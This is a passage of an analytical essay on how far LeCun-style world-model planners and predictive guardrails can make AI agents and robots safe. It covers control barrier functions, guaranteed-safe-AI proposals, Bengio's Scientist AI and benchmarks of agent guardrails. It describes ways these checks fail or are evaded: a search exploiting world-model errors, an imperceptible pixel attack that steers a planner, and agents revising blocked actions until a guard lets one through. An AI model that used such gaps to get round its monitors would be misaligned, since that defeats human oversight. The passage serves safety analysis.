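The policy learns by copying the planner. The system plans in full and records the best action it finds in each state. Training then adjusts the policy A to bring its output A(s_t) as close as possible to the recorded action. After enough examples, the skill no longer requires careful planning, and LeCun describes it as "compiled".

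When the policy acts, it uses neither the world model nor the cost, so the system does not check the action against the guardrail before the robot moves. The cost module still scores the current state, and the world model may still make a prediction, but the system stores these results only for later learning.

A compiled policy is therefore much like a fine-tuned language model. The guardrail influenced its training, just as raters' judgements influence a chatbot's, but is no longer applied when the policy runs. Developers can measure how often the policy breaks the limit, but they can no longer cite the guardrail as a reason why it never will.

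Suppose the guardrail forbids bringing the blade within 30 centimetres of the cook. The quickest path often runs exactly 30 centimetres away, so the planner will often choose it. A policy that copies this path with small errors in both directions will break the limit about half the time. Designers can make the planner keep 36 centimetres away while it produces the training examples. If the policy's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, it will then break the 30-centimetre limit in about 0.13% of cases. That rate is far better, but it is not zero, and it depends on the errors staying that small in new kitchens.

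A policy can also drift into states that the planner never visited, a problem Razied illustrated with chess commentary. LeCun's design has an advantage over training on human examples here, because developers can start the planner from any state the policy reaches and add its solution to the training data, without a person having to demonstrate the recovery.

*A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, a set of lecture slides (LeCun, 2022), also lists a safer use for the policy, which is to supply a first draft of a plan that the planner then checks and improves. The guardrail applies to the final plan, but the robot saves less time than it would by acting on the policy directly. Anyone who claims that such a robot is safe by design needs to specify which of its actions go through the planner, because the time and computation that planning requires give designers a strong incentive to skip it.

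### Penalties and limits

Even when the robot does plan, the guardrail's effect depends on whether it is a soft penalty or a hard constraint. The search adds a soft penalty to the task cost, while a hard constraint rules a plan out whatever its benefit. Suppose the search has found three plans for the knife: plan A goes straight past the cook, plan B takes the long way round, and plan C does nothing. The soft penalty is the predicted probability of injury multiplied by a weight.

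| Plan | Task cost | Predicted probability of injury | Total with weight 20 | Total with weight 100 | Total with weight 100 and task costs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.08 | **2.6** | 9 | **18** |
| B | 4 | 0.01 | 4.2 | **5** | 41 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

With a weight of 20, the robot chooses A, which has an 8% chance of injuring the cook. With a weight of 100, it chooses B. The choice changes at a weight of about 43, where the penalty for A's extra risk equals the value of the time it saves. The robot would do nothing only if the weight were above 600.

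If the task costs rise tenfold, the weight of 100 is no longer enough and the robot goes back to A, although the danger to the cook is the same. The costs could rise because the configurator gives the task a higher priority, someone tells the robot to hurry, or an engineer starts measuring delay in different units. Whether a penalty weight is safe therefore depends on the task costs that the robot will face.

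A hard limit of 0.02 on the probability of injury rules out A, and no instruction to hurry can change that. The robot then compares only B and C and selects B, whether their costs are 4 and 10 or 40 and 100.

LeCun has described guardrails both as costs to be weighed and as hard limits. In his 2022 paper the cost terms add up, and in the Harvard slides the system also minimises guardrail costs along with the task cost. In the July 2025 talk that Digital Watch transcribed, he said the system can do "nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and called this "safe by construction". Those words fit only a hard limit, because in a weighted sum a large enough benefit can outweigh the guardrail. A very large penalty can have the same effect as a hard limit, but only if the designers know how much task costs can differ between plans. If they never differ by more than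 100, a fixed penalty of 101 for any plan that exceeds the limit is enough, as long as at least one plan stays within the limit.

With a hard limit, the robot ignores differences in risk below 0.02, so it would choose a plan with a risk of 0.019 over plan B, which has a risk of 0.01, if the riskier plan were even slightly quicker. Designers can fix this by using a penalty and a limit together. A harder problem is that a limit on each plan doesn't limit the total risk. A robot that carried out plan B 50 times would have a 39% chance of injuring someone at least once. Replanning can have the same effect within a single errand, because each new plan can carry a risk of up to 0.02 unless the system keeps a running total of the risk it has already taken.

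Finally, there may be no plan within the limit. Plan C happened to be perfectly safe, but a robot already swinging its arm when a child runs in may have no harmless option left. It then needs a rule for choosing the least bad plan, and the hard limit doesn't provide one.

### What the guarantee depends on

With a hard limit, and with a robot that plans every movement, designers can offer a guarantee in this form:

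The robot avoids the harm if the world model predicts correctly, the constraint covers the harm, at least one plan satisfies the constraint, and the optimiser chooses such a plan.

On its own, a hard limit rules out only predicted harm. The first two conditions extend the guarantee to actual harm, and the last two ensure that the robot has a plan within the limit and selects it. The guarantee is weaker when the limit is on a probability. In the knife example, each plan the robot carries through has at most a 2% chance of causing injury, if the predicted probabilities are right.

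LeCun's architecture supplies less of this than the phrase "safe by construction" suggests.

| Condition | What the architecture supplies |
|---|---|
| The world model predicts correctly | A module that makes predictions, which researchers have to train and test |
| The constraint captures the harm | A place for the constraint, which designers have to write or train |
| A permitted plan exists | Nothing, unless designers add a safe fallback |
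| The optimiser respects the constraint | This condition in full, if the limit is hard and the system rejects every plan that breaks it |

The optimiser meets its condition if it rejects every plan whose predicted states break the limit, even if it doesn't find the best plan. A few lines of ordinary code can check each plan before the robot moves. A weak search then makes the robot slow or clumsy, but not dangerous. With a soft penalty, a weak search can be dangerous, because it may settle on plan A without ever finding plan B.

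In 2022 LeCun described designing and training the world model as arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. In the 2025 talk he said that designing guardrails that rule out dangerous behaviour is "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. He also said that an AI system is about as likely to harm people as your next jetliner is to blow up. This comparison is better understood as a target than as an estimate, because the airline figure comes from decades of flights and accident investigations, and nobody has comparable records for general-purpose planners.

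The planner still has an advantage over the token loop, because a hard limit makes its choice of plan depend on the outcome it predicts. OpenAI's agents could write down a limit and then cross it. If the robot does cause harm, investigators can also look for the condition that failed, whereas a harmful answer from a language model may have no cause more specific than its weights.

### What control theory can prove

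For some machines, engineers can prove that the conditions hold. LeCun describes his planning cycle as essentially *model-predictive control*, which he traces back to the 1950s. The main difference is that his world model and cost function are learned, whereas control engineers usually start with equations for the machine, which let them prove facts about it.

One of their results concerns the danger that the planner runs out of permitted plans. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can slow down by at most 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 centimetres to stop. Its planner looks only 0.2 seconds ahead, and the robot covers 20 centimetres in that time at full speed. The planner therefore predicts no collision until the wall is 20 centimetres away, when it is too late to stop.

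To prevent this, designers can require every plan to end in a state where the robot can safely stay, such as standing still. If the robot has such a plan now, it will have one at the next step too, because it can carry out the rest of the old plan and then remain where it is. The same argument applies at every later step, so a permitted plan will always exist as long as one existed at the start and the predictions are correct. Engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. The requirement limits the robot's speed, because the robot must always be able to stop within the horizon. With a horizon of 0.2 seconds, it can't go faster than 0.4 metres per second.

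This works only if standing still is safe. A cook can back into a knife that isn't moving, so designers might require each plan to end with the blade covered or pointing at the floor.

The predictions don't have to be perfect if engineers know how wrong they can be. Suppose each step can put the blade up to 1 centimetre away from its predicted position. Over ten steps these errors could add up to 10 centimetres, so the plan has to keep the blade 40 centimetres from the cook to guarantee 30. If the robot corrects half of the accumulated error at each step, the total can't exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 centimetres, so a planned clearance of 32 centimetres is enough.

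A *control barrier function* gives a similar assurance without planning far ahead. Engineers write down a function h(s) that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The controller may take an action only if

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(s_t)

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, it can't be negative after the next step, and so on for ever. With a 30-centimetre limit, h could be the blade's distance from the cook minus 30. At a distance of 80 centimetres, h is 50. If γ is 0.2, the next step can reduce h to 40 at most, a distance of 70 centimetres, and the step after that to 32. The robot can keep approaching, but it has to slow down, and it never crosses the limit. If the predicted distance may be off by 2 centimetres, engineers add 2 to the right-hand side.

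The difficult part is finding a function h that always leaves the robot with an allowed action. If the robot cannot stop instantly, h has to depend on speed as well as distance. At 1 metre per second, for example, the robot needs 25 centimetres to brake, on top of the 30 centimetres. For a machine with many joints, finding a suitable function can be a research project in itself.

Engineers can use either method to build a *safety filter*, which checks each action that another controller proposes. The filter allows the action if it meets the barrier condition, or if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest allowed action or starts a safe stop. The proof holds wherever the proposed action came from, so a filter could restore the guarantee that LeCun's robot loses when it acts on a compiled policy. It would work equally well if a language model were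 controlling the robot. This weakens the safety case for choosing a planner, at least where a filter is available.

Such filters need a measurable state, equations with a known error bound, and a harm that engineers can describe in terms of that state. These requirements are realistic for the robot's own body. LeCun suggests giving an agent a separate model of itself, because its own movements are easier to predict than the rest of the world. A provable bound is most likely for a model of this kind. For example, engineers could prove that an arm never exceeds a certain speed near a person, but they have no equation with a known error bound for what the cook will do next or how somebody will respond to an email. If they estimate the bound from data instead, the guarantee holds only with some probability, and only if new situations resemble the data.

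### Proofs about larger systems

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several research programmes under that name and defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

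The evidence can be a proof that covers all inputs, or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. The specification should reflect how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after public deliberation.

The verifier is the main addition to LeCun's design. His planner searches for a good plan and checks that it is safe in the same minimisation. A separate verifier can be much simpler than the system it checks, and a regulator can examine the verifier's output without trusting the developer.

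Under this definition, the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes. The guarantee then requires only that the actual outcome fall within that range, not that the model predict exactly what will happen. For example, a model might assume that the cook can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, which is much easier to defend than a forecast of where she will go. But if the robot takes half a second to stop, she could cover a metre in that time, so the robot has to stay 1.3 metres away to maintain its minimum distance of 30 centimetres. In a small kitchen, it might never reach the table. This caution makes the guarantee more certain but the robot less useful, and more usefulness is lost as tasks become more open-ended.

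This is in some tension with the way LeCun builds world models. His models discard details that are hard to predict, such as the folds of the apron, and this is supposed to be their strength. But a guaranteed safe system may discard only details that have no bearing on the harm, and some hard-to-predict details do bear on it, such as a child's hand reaching up from behind the table.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the effort is necessary because testing alone can't provide high confidence. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also use bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers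 can measure the strength of steel and estimate the heaviest load. For an agent that deals with people, researchers would first need to define mathematically what harm is and what it means for the agent to have caused it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite proposals for both and agree that neither is easy to formalise in general.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero about LeJEPA, a method for training world models from raw observations such as video. Under certain conditions, the trained model recovers the true variables behind the observations, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation of the coordinates. Planning with the learned variables then leads to the same actions as planning with the true ones. The researchers wrote the proofs in Lean, so a computer can check them.

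The conditional guarantee needs results like this, which replace "the world model predicts correctly" with assumptions that someone can examine. These assumptions are demanding, however. The true variables must follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and the training data must cover the possible states roughly evenly. According to Tech Times, the model recovered the joint angles of a simulated robot arm almost perfectly from evenly spread data, but much less well from the data of an arm pursuing a goal. A household robot would naturally collect the second kind of data. The rotation also matters for guardrails, because a learned coordinate may mix the blade's position with the cook's. Designers would still have to work out how to express "within 30 centimetres" in the model's coordinates.

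Tests of guardrails are separate evidence from theorems about world models. The V-JEPA 2 results concern reaching goals, so they aren't evidence about guardrails. In safe reinforcement learning, researchers have combined learned world models with explicit limits on penalties for unsafe behavior, mostly in simulation. These limits usually apply to the average penalty over many runs, so a single run can exceed them. The researchers report how often violations occurred.

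A convincing test of LeCun's proposal would run the same planner on the same tasks with and without its guardrail, increase the weight on the task until a soft penalty no longer kept the planner within the limit, and include people or objects that behave in ways the training data didn't cover. It should record both predicted and actual states. If the robot hurt someone while following a plan it had predicted would break the limit, the fault would lie with the optimiser. If the predicted states stayed within the limit but the actual states broke it, the fault would lie with the world model. If someone got hurt without any state breaking the limit, the fault would lie with the guardrail.

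## What happens when the world model is wrong

A planner with a hard limit rejects only plans that it predicts will break the limit. In the knife example, if the world model put the risk of the direct path past the cook at 0.015 instead of 0.08, the robot could take that path, because 0.015 is under the limit of 0.02. A model can be accurate on average and still make such mistakes. Its errors grow as it predicts further ahead, and a planner that searches for the lowest predicted cost tends to choose plans whose cost the model underestimates.

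### How prediction errors grow

To predict several steps ahead, a world model starts each prediction from its previous one, much as a language model continues its own text. Suppose its prediction of the next state from any real state is off by at most ε. Suppose also that if the model starts from two states a distance d apart, its predictions for the next step are at most L × d apart. L measures how sensitive the system is to small differences. It is below 1 for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, where differences shrink, and above 1 for a pencil balanced on its tip, where they grow.

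Let E_t be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after t steps. At the next step, the old error grows by a factor of at most L, and the model adds a new error of at most ε:

E_{t+1} ≤ L × E_t + ε

The error starts at zero, so after H steps

E_H ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^{H−1}) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is 1, the sum is εH. With ε = 0.01, L = 1.1 and H = 20, the bound is about 0.57. If the unit is metres, a model that is off by at most a centimetre per step could be off by 57 centimetres after 20 steps, nearly twice the distance the robot was meant to keep from the cook.

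| Sensitivity L | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 4.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 73 |

When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so a planner faces a problem similar to the one LeCun expresses as (1 − e)ⁿ. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which describes the world model that controlled robot arms in two laboratories, lists accumulating error in autoregressive prediction as one of the limits on long plans.

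Like LeCun's formula, the bound doesn't account for recovery. A robot that replans after every action observes the world each time, which resets its prediction error to zero. This helps a lot when the robot can correct a bad movement with the next one, but it doesn't help the robot decide whether to let go of a glass above a tiled floor, because the glass will have broken by the time the camera shows the mistake.

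The bound is also a worst case, and real errors often partly cancel. It is hard to calculate because it depends on ε, the learned model's largest error in any state the plan might reach. Engineers can measure the model's average error on test data, but the largest error is much harder to know.

### How a search finds the model's mistakes

The predicted cost of a plan is its true cost plus the model's error:

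Ĉ(a) = C(a) + error(a)

A plan can score well because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost, and the search treats both cases the same. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will typically be about 6.8. With only ten plans, it would be about 8.5. Even though the model's errors average zero across all plans, it tends to underestimate the cost of the plan the search picks, and the underestimate grows as the search covers more plans. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

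A hard limit on risk can also fail when the world model underestimates a plan's risk. Suppose the model misjudges one dangerous plan in 1,000 badly enough to let it through. A random test of 300 dangerous plans would probably find no such mistake. A search that considers 9,000 dangerous plans will find about nine that the model wrongly allows, and if those are quicker than the safe plans, it will choose one.

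In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in planners that use published world models. In one task, Wall, a simulated agent has to get from one room to another through a door. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. It repeats this for 30 rounds. The researchers ran the planner's current plan in the simulator after every round, which shows whether more searching helps.

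More rounds of search helped until round 11, when 56% of the plans succeeded. Success then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved in earlier rounds. In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. Tian and colleagues compare such plans to adversarial images, which someone has adjusted until a classifier confidently mislabels them, although here the planner's ordinary search produced the plans without anyone attacking the system.

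Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, the planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved. In the other six it lost 8% or less, so the effect is common but not universal. They also cite an older case that Boney and colleagues reported in model-based reinforcement learning, in which the true return fell as planning went on while the predicted return stayed high.

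The obvious defences did not work well. Restricting actions to the range in the training data cut the loss on Wall from 52% to 37%. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the loss stayed at 16%, because most of the bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. The researchers also tested scores meant to flag unfamiliar situations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none exceeded 0.63 in separating bad plans from good ones. The search had already selected plans whose predicted outcome looked like the goal, so little in the predictions looked unusual.

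Their fix compares a plan with its predicted results. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates what actions would lead from one to the other, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions don't match these estimates. On Wall, success rose from 39% to 76%, with at most 3.1% more planning time. On the cube task with regular replanning, it rose from 70% to 81%, so replanning alone had not removed the problem. Much of the trouble on Wall came from wrong position labels in the training data, and a model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%.

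In these experiments, a failed plan only missed its goal, and none of the planners had a guardrail. If one had, the same search would have favoured plans whose danger the model failed to predict. How often that would happen is an open question, but it probably depends on whether safe plans are easy to find, because a planner with an easy and truly safe option gains less from a plan the model wrongly predicts is safe.

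### What learned planners can do on real robots

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-planning version of V-JEPA 2, follows LeCun's planning cycle. Its objective is to minimize the difference between the predicted result of a short sequence of actions and a picture of the goal. *V-JEPA 2* compares it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. Each figure in the table is the success rate over 20 trials, ten in each of two laboratories.

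| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials, a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 94%. The robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, an apparently simpler task, probably because the researchers gave it two extra pictures of intermediate stages for the longer task. Even so, the robot was much better than the imitator at handling objects in rooms it had never seen.

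The details give less reason to rely on the predictions. In one reaching test, the predicted cost was lowest for a movement about half as long as the correct one. The direction was right, so the robot could make up the difference by replanning, and in the reaching tests it got within 4 centimetres of its goal. The model also had to infer from a single camera which way the arm would move, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. They limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because large movements were unfamiliar to the model. Choosing an action took 16 seconds, and a cook walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover 22 metres in that time.

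Meta's next model of this kind is much larger. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Prediction error fell so regularly with more computing power that they could forecast the quality of larger models from smaller ones. On a real robot arm, larger models succeeded more often at grasping, lifting, and picking and placing objects. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident.

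This is good evidence that LeCun's approach can improve with scale, as language models did, but the fitted curve includes a constant error term that no amount of computation would remove. More importantly for safety, RoboJEPA's objective, like V-JEPA 2-AC's, has no guardrail and scores only the predicted state at the end of the plan.

A guardrail has to judge individual plans, and a world model's average accuracy can improve without making it easier to tell which plan will fail. Zholus and colleagues found that models with lower prediction error plan better. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a platform for testing world models, reports that prediction error correlates poorly with planning success. The results are compatible because Zholus and colleagues compared models of different sizes, while *stable-worldmodel* compares individual plans made with the same model.

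### Unusual and hostile inputs

LeCun's long-tail argument is that a language model can fail on any prompt unlike its training data. World models have the same difficulty with images. In the platform's tests, mild visual changes, such as different colours or a few extra squares in the scene, sharply reduced most models' planning success. When *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) changed only the background behind a task, which didn't affect how anything moved, the success of DINO-WM, the world model in the Wall experiment, fell by 10% to 40% of its original level.

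Several groups are working on this. *JEPA-Bisim* trains a model to treat situations as the same when they lead to the same consequences. With only 1,000 training examples, its average loss across five visual changes was 7.8%, compared with 47.6% for DINO-WM. As researchers added more noise to the image, *Flow-JEPA* (2026) generally kept a higher success rate than LeWorldModel, a recent model in LeCun's style.

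*CF-JEPA* (2026) separates the parts of a scene that the robot controls from the parts it doesn't, and was the only model in its tests that did not break down when irrelevant things moved in the background. But it assumes that the uncontrolled part never affects the controlled part. A person working next to the robot violates this assumption, as the paper points out, and the robot most needs a guardrail when someone is that close.

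*AdaJEPA* (2026) instead lets the model keep learning while the robot works, updating the model's last layers each time the robot replans. This should help in a new kitchen, but it complicates any safety case because engineers would no longer be running the model whose error bound they measured before deployment.

An attacker can mislead a planner with changes too small for a person to see. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) altered the picture of the goal given to a planner that used LeWorldModel. They changed each pixel by at most 4 out of 255 brightness levels, and the planner pushed a block to a place the attacker chose. Random noise of twice that size did no harm. The attack is the planner's equivalent of a jailbreak, and it closely resembles LeCun's own example of the random string that makes a language model misbehave. The attack needs control over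 the goal picture, which a robot's owner could protect, but it shows that testing with random noise reveals little about what a deliberate attacker could do.

### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

Engineers can try prediction-based guardrails on existing language-model agents without waiting for general-purpose robots, and several research groups have done so.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to catch actions that look harmless at the time but cause problems later. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a project changes the computer's main version of Python. The project then runs, but other programs that depended on the old version stop working. SafePred uses a second language model as the world model. Before each action, this model receives the state of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety policies. It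 describes what the action will do immediately and how it may affect the task later, and names any policies it would break. A simple rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

Policy compliance rose from 87.0% to 99.0% on a test of agents that use a computer, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on a set of prompt-injection attacks. The agent also completed more tasks, perhaps because the explanations helped it find another way. The gains depended heavily on the predictor. With open models not specially trained for the job, compliance on the first test rose by only five to seven points, and task success barely changed or fell slightly. A language model judged compliance, so some of the measured gains could reflect its errors.

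Asking a large language model about every action is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that takes about 25 milliseconds. A small recurrent network keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and predicts how the proposed action would change it. The guardrail uses this prediction to compute one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over several steps, as when an agent finds a confidential file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link. It then allows, holds or blocks the action.

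On the test that supplied its training data, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. That test probably had only 27 runs of each kind, because both rates are multiples of 1/27 for every guardrail compared, so DreamGuard's 3.7% would be a single false alarm. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injections, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe ones.

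That jump matters because DreamGuard sets its thresholds by a method with a statistical guarantee. The method takes the highest risk score from each of a set of safe runs and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would trigger an alarm. If new safe runs come from the same source, the false-alarm rate should stay near that share. AgentDojo's runs came from a different source, and the rate did not stay near it. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so it doesn't limit the share of dangerous runs that the guardrail misses.

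Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred and found that it caught only 14.7% to 37.5% of unsafe runs across four benchmarks. Their own system competes with SafePred, and they measured how often SafePred flagged a dangerous run, whereas Chen and colleagues measured how often an agent that could revise its plan stayed within the rules. Even so, it is hard to be confident that SafePred's 97.6% would hold outside the tests its makers reported.

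Blocking an action is sometimes dangerous in itself. A car approaching an obstacle at speed is not safer if its guardrail refuses to steer. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore adapted the safety filters of control theory to agents that read and write text. They start from a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far a state is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. The value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe:

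V(s) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ(s_t)]

If V is zero or more, there is some way to stay safe. The filter allows any action that keeps V positive, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest V. When engineers can compute V exactly, this gives the kind of safety proof that control theory offers. Here, though, a one-billion-parameter language model learned an approximation of V from simulated outcomes.

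In a driving simulation, the learned filter got the car safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, given the same job with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%. A comparable filter with access to the true positions of everything succeeded in 85.2%. The learned filter's main weakness was in its learned estimate of whether it could recover, not in its mathematics. The estimate was too high, so the filter identified only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery would fail.

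Pandya and colleagues also found that a monitor trained to recognise only whether the next action causes a crash warned too late. Their method avoids this by learning from what happens several steps later. The method needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, and such simulators are available for obstacles and shopping carts but not for most of what an office agent does.

### When the guardrail enforces its predictions

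*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) is the most careful test so far of whether prediction itself makes agents safer. It compared three setups. In the first, the agent acted without outside predictions. In the second, the agent could consult a world model. In the third, a guard used the world model to check each eligible action and sent the action back for revision if the predicted risk was too high. The agents worked on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. By default, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

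The table compares the first arrangement with the last. Safety adherence is a score out of 100 for staying within the limits on tools, resources and information. Safe success is the share of all runs in which checks confirmed that the agent completed the household task safely.

| Agent | Safety adherence, digital tasks | Task completion, digital tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
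| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

On the digital tasks, enforcing predictions raised safety adherence for every model. On the household tasks, it helped Gemini a great deal, made little difference to Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra, and made GLM worse. Without the guard, the agents completed 78% to 99% of the household tasks, but seldom with confirmed safety. The guard multiplied the number of tokens per task by 6.3 in the digital environment and by 3.2 in the household one.

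Simply offering agents the world model's predictions did little to improve safety. Safety adherence on the digital tasks fell by 3.4 points for Qwen and 1.9 for GLM, and rose by 2.6 for GPT-5.6-Terra. The agents consulted the world model in at most 47% of digital runs and 16% of household runs. On the digital tasks, they usually changed their next action after consulting it, but the change was from unsafe to safe in only 0% to 20% of recorded cases. Agents sometimes treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to proceed without further checks.

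To find out why, Zhao and colleagues used recorded runs to test how well seven models could predict which later actions would be risky. Several models missed many more risks when predicting beyond the current action, although their overall accuracy held up. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are safe. If 50 actions in 1,000 are risky, a predictor that always answers "safe" is right 95% of the time but misses all 50 risky actions.

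They then tampered with the predictions that Qwen received on digital tasks. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised safety adherence by a further 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent does not faithfully use the predictions' content. This is only partly convincing, because the guard's original judgement of which actions were risky stayed in place. The guard could still block the same sorts of action, so the result mainly shows that the gain didn't depend on a relevant explanation.

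A better test is to reverse the guard's judgement, so that it blocks actions it predicted to be safe and allows those it predicted to be risky. Safety adherence then rose to 90.1, higher than with correct predictions, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little has few chances to break rules, and this may also explain some of the benefit of an ordinary guard. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

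The researchers also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the guard the actual result instead of a prediction. Safety adherence was 84.7, about the same as with the language model's predictions. More accurate predictions of each action's result would therefore not have prevented the remaining violations, which arose from how the agent's actions combined or from what it did next.

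Letting an agent revise a blocked action brings back the problem of search, because the agent can keep trying versions until the guard allows one. If the guard has an independent 10% chance of missing the danger in each version of a harmful action, an agent that tries five versions has a 41% chance of getting at least one through. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

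These experiments do not directly test LeCun's design, because the world models were language models and the agents chose their actions by generating text. In his planner, the predicted cost determines the choice, so the system could not ignore a predicted harm as the agents did. But the world model would be no better at predicting distant risks, and a planner that searches thousands of options would be more likely to choose one whose cost is wrongly predicted to be low than an agent that revises an action a few times.

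### Planning cautiously under uncertainty

If the model may be wrong, the planner could allow for that. A common method is to train several world models that differ in their random starting points or their data, and to distrust plans on which they disagree. The planner might add a penalty for disagreement to the average predicted cost:

C_cautious(a) = average of Ĉ_m(a) + κ × spread of Ĉ_m(a)

where m runs over the models and κ sets the degree of caution. For a hard limit, it can require every model to predict an acceptable risk:

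max over m of P_m(harm | a) ≤ limit

This rule makes the guarantee easier to satisfy, because it requires only that at least one model in the group not underestimate the plan's risk, rather than that a particular model be right. It also makes the search less dangerous, because an unsafe plan can pass only if all the models underestimate its risk.

How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each of five models misses a hazard 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 100,000 cases. If most of the mistakes come from a shared gap in their data, so that the models all miss the same 8% of hazards, the combined failure rate is at least 8%. In the Wall experiment, training several models on the same wrong position labels could easily have given them all the same error. An ensemble also takes more computation. RoboJEPA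 makes a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty, and an ensemble of its largest version would mean running several models with 8 billion parameters each.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. It would come up with theories that explain the available data, and answer questions by weighing what the different theories imply. One intended use is as a guardrail for an agent built by someone else. When the agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would lead to harm, and block it if that probability was too high.

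If D is the data and τ stands for a theory, the estimate is

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(harm | a, τ), summed over all theories

A theory that fits the data and predicts disaster therefore counts even if a more likely theory predicts nothing bad. An ordinary model that has settled on a single explanation would ignore it. The formula also shows how far the estimate can be trusted. Every term in the sum is zero or more, so if τ* is the correct theory,

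P(harm | a, τ*) ≤ P(harm | a, D) / P(τ* | D)

Suppose the system estimates a risk of one in 10,000. If it gives the correct theory a weight of 1%, the actual risk could be as high as 1%. If its theories don't include the correct one, that weight is zero and the estimate puts no limit on the actual risk. Blocking any action that is dangerous according to some reasonably plausible theory would be safer, but it would also block many harmless actions, since with enough theories one of them will usually predict harm.

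The sum over all theories is also impossible to compute for a realistic problem, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and that learned model would have its own errors. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail accepts could find those errors, just as the planner on Wall found errors in its model. Having no goals would remove one reason for Scientist AI to give misleading answers, but it would not make the answers accurate.

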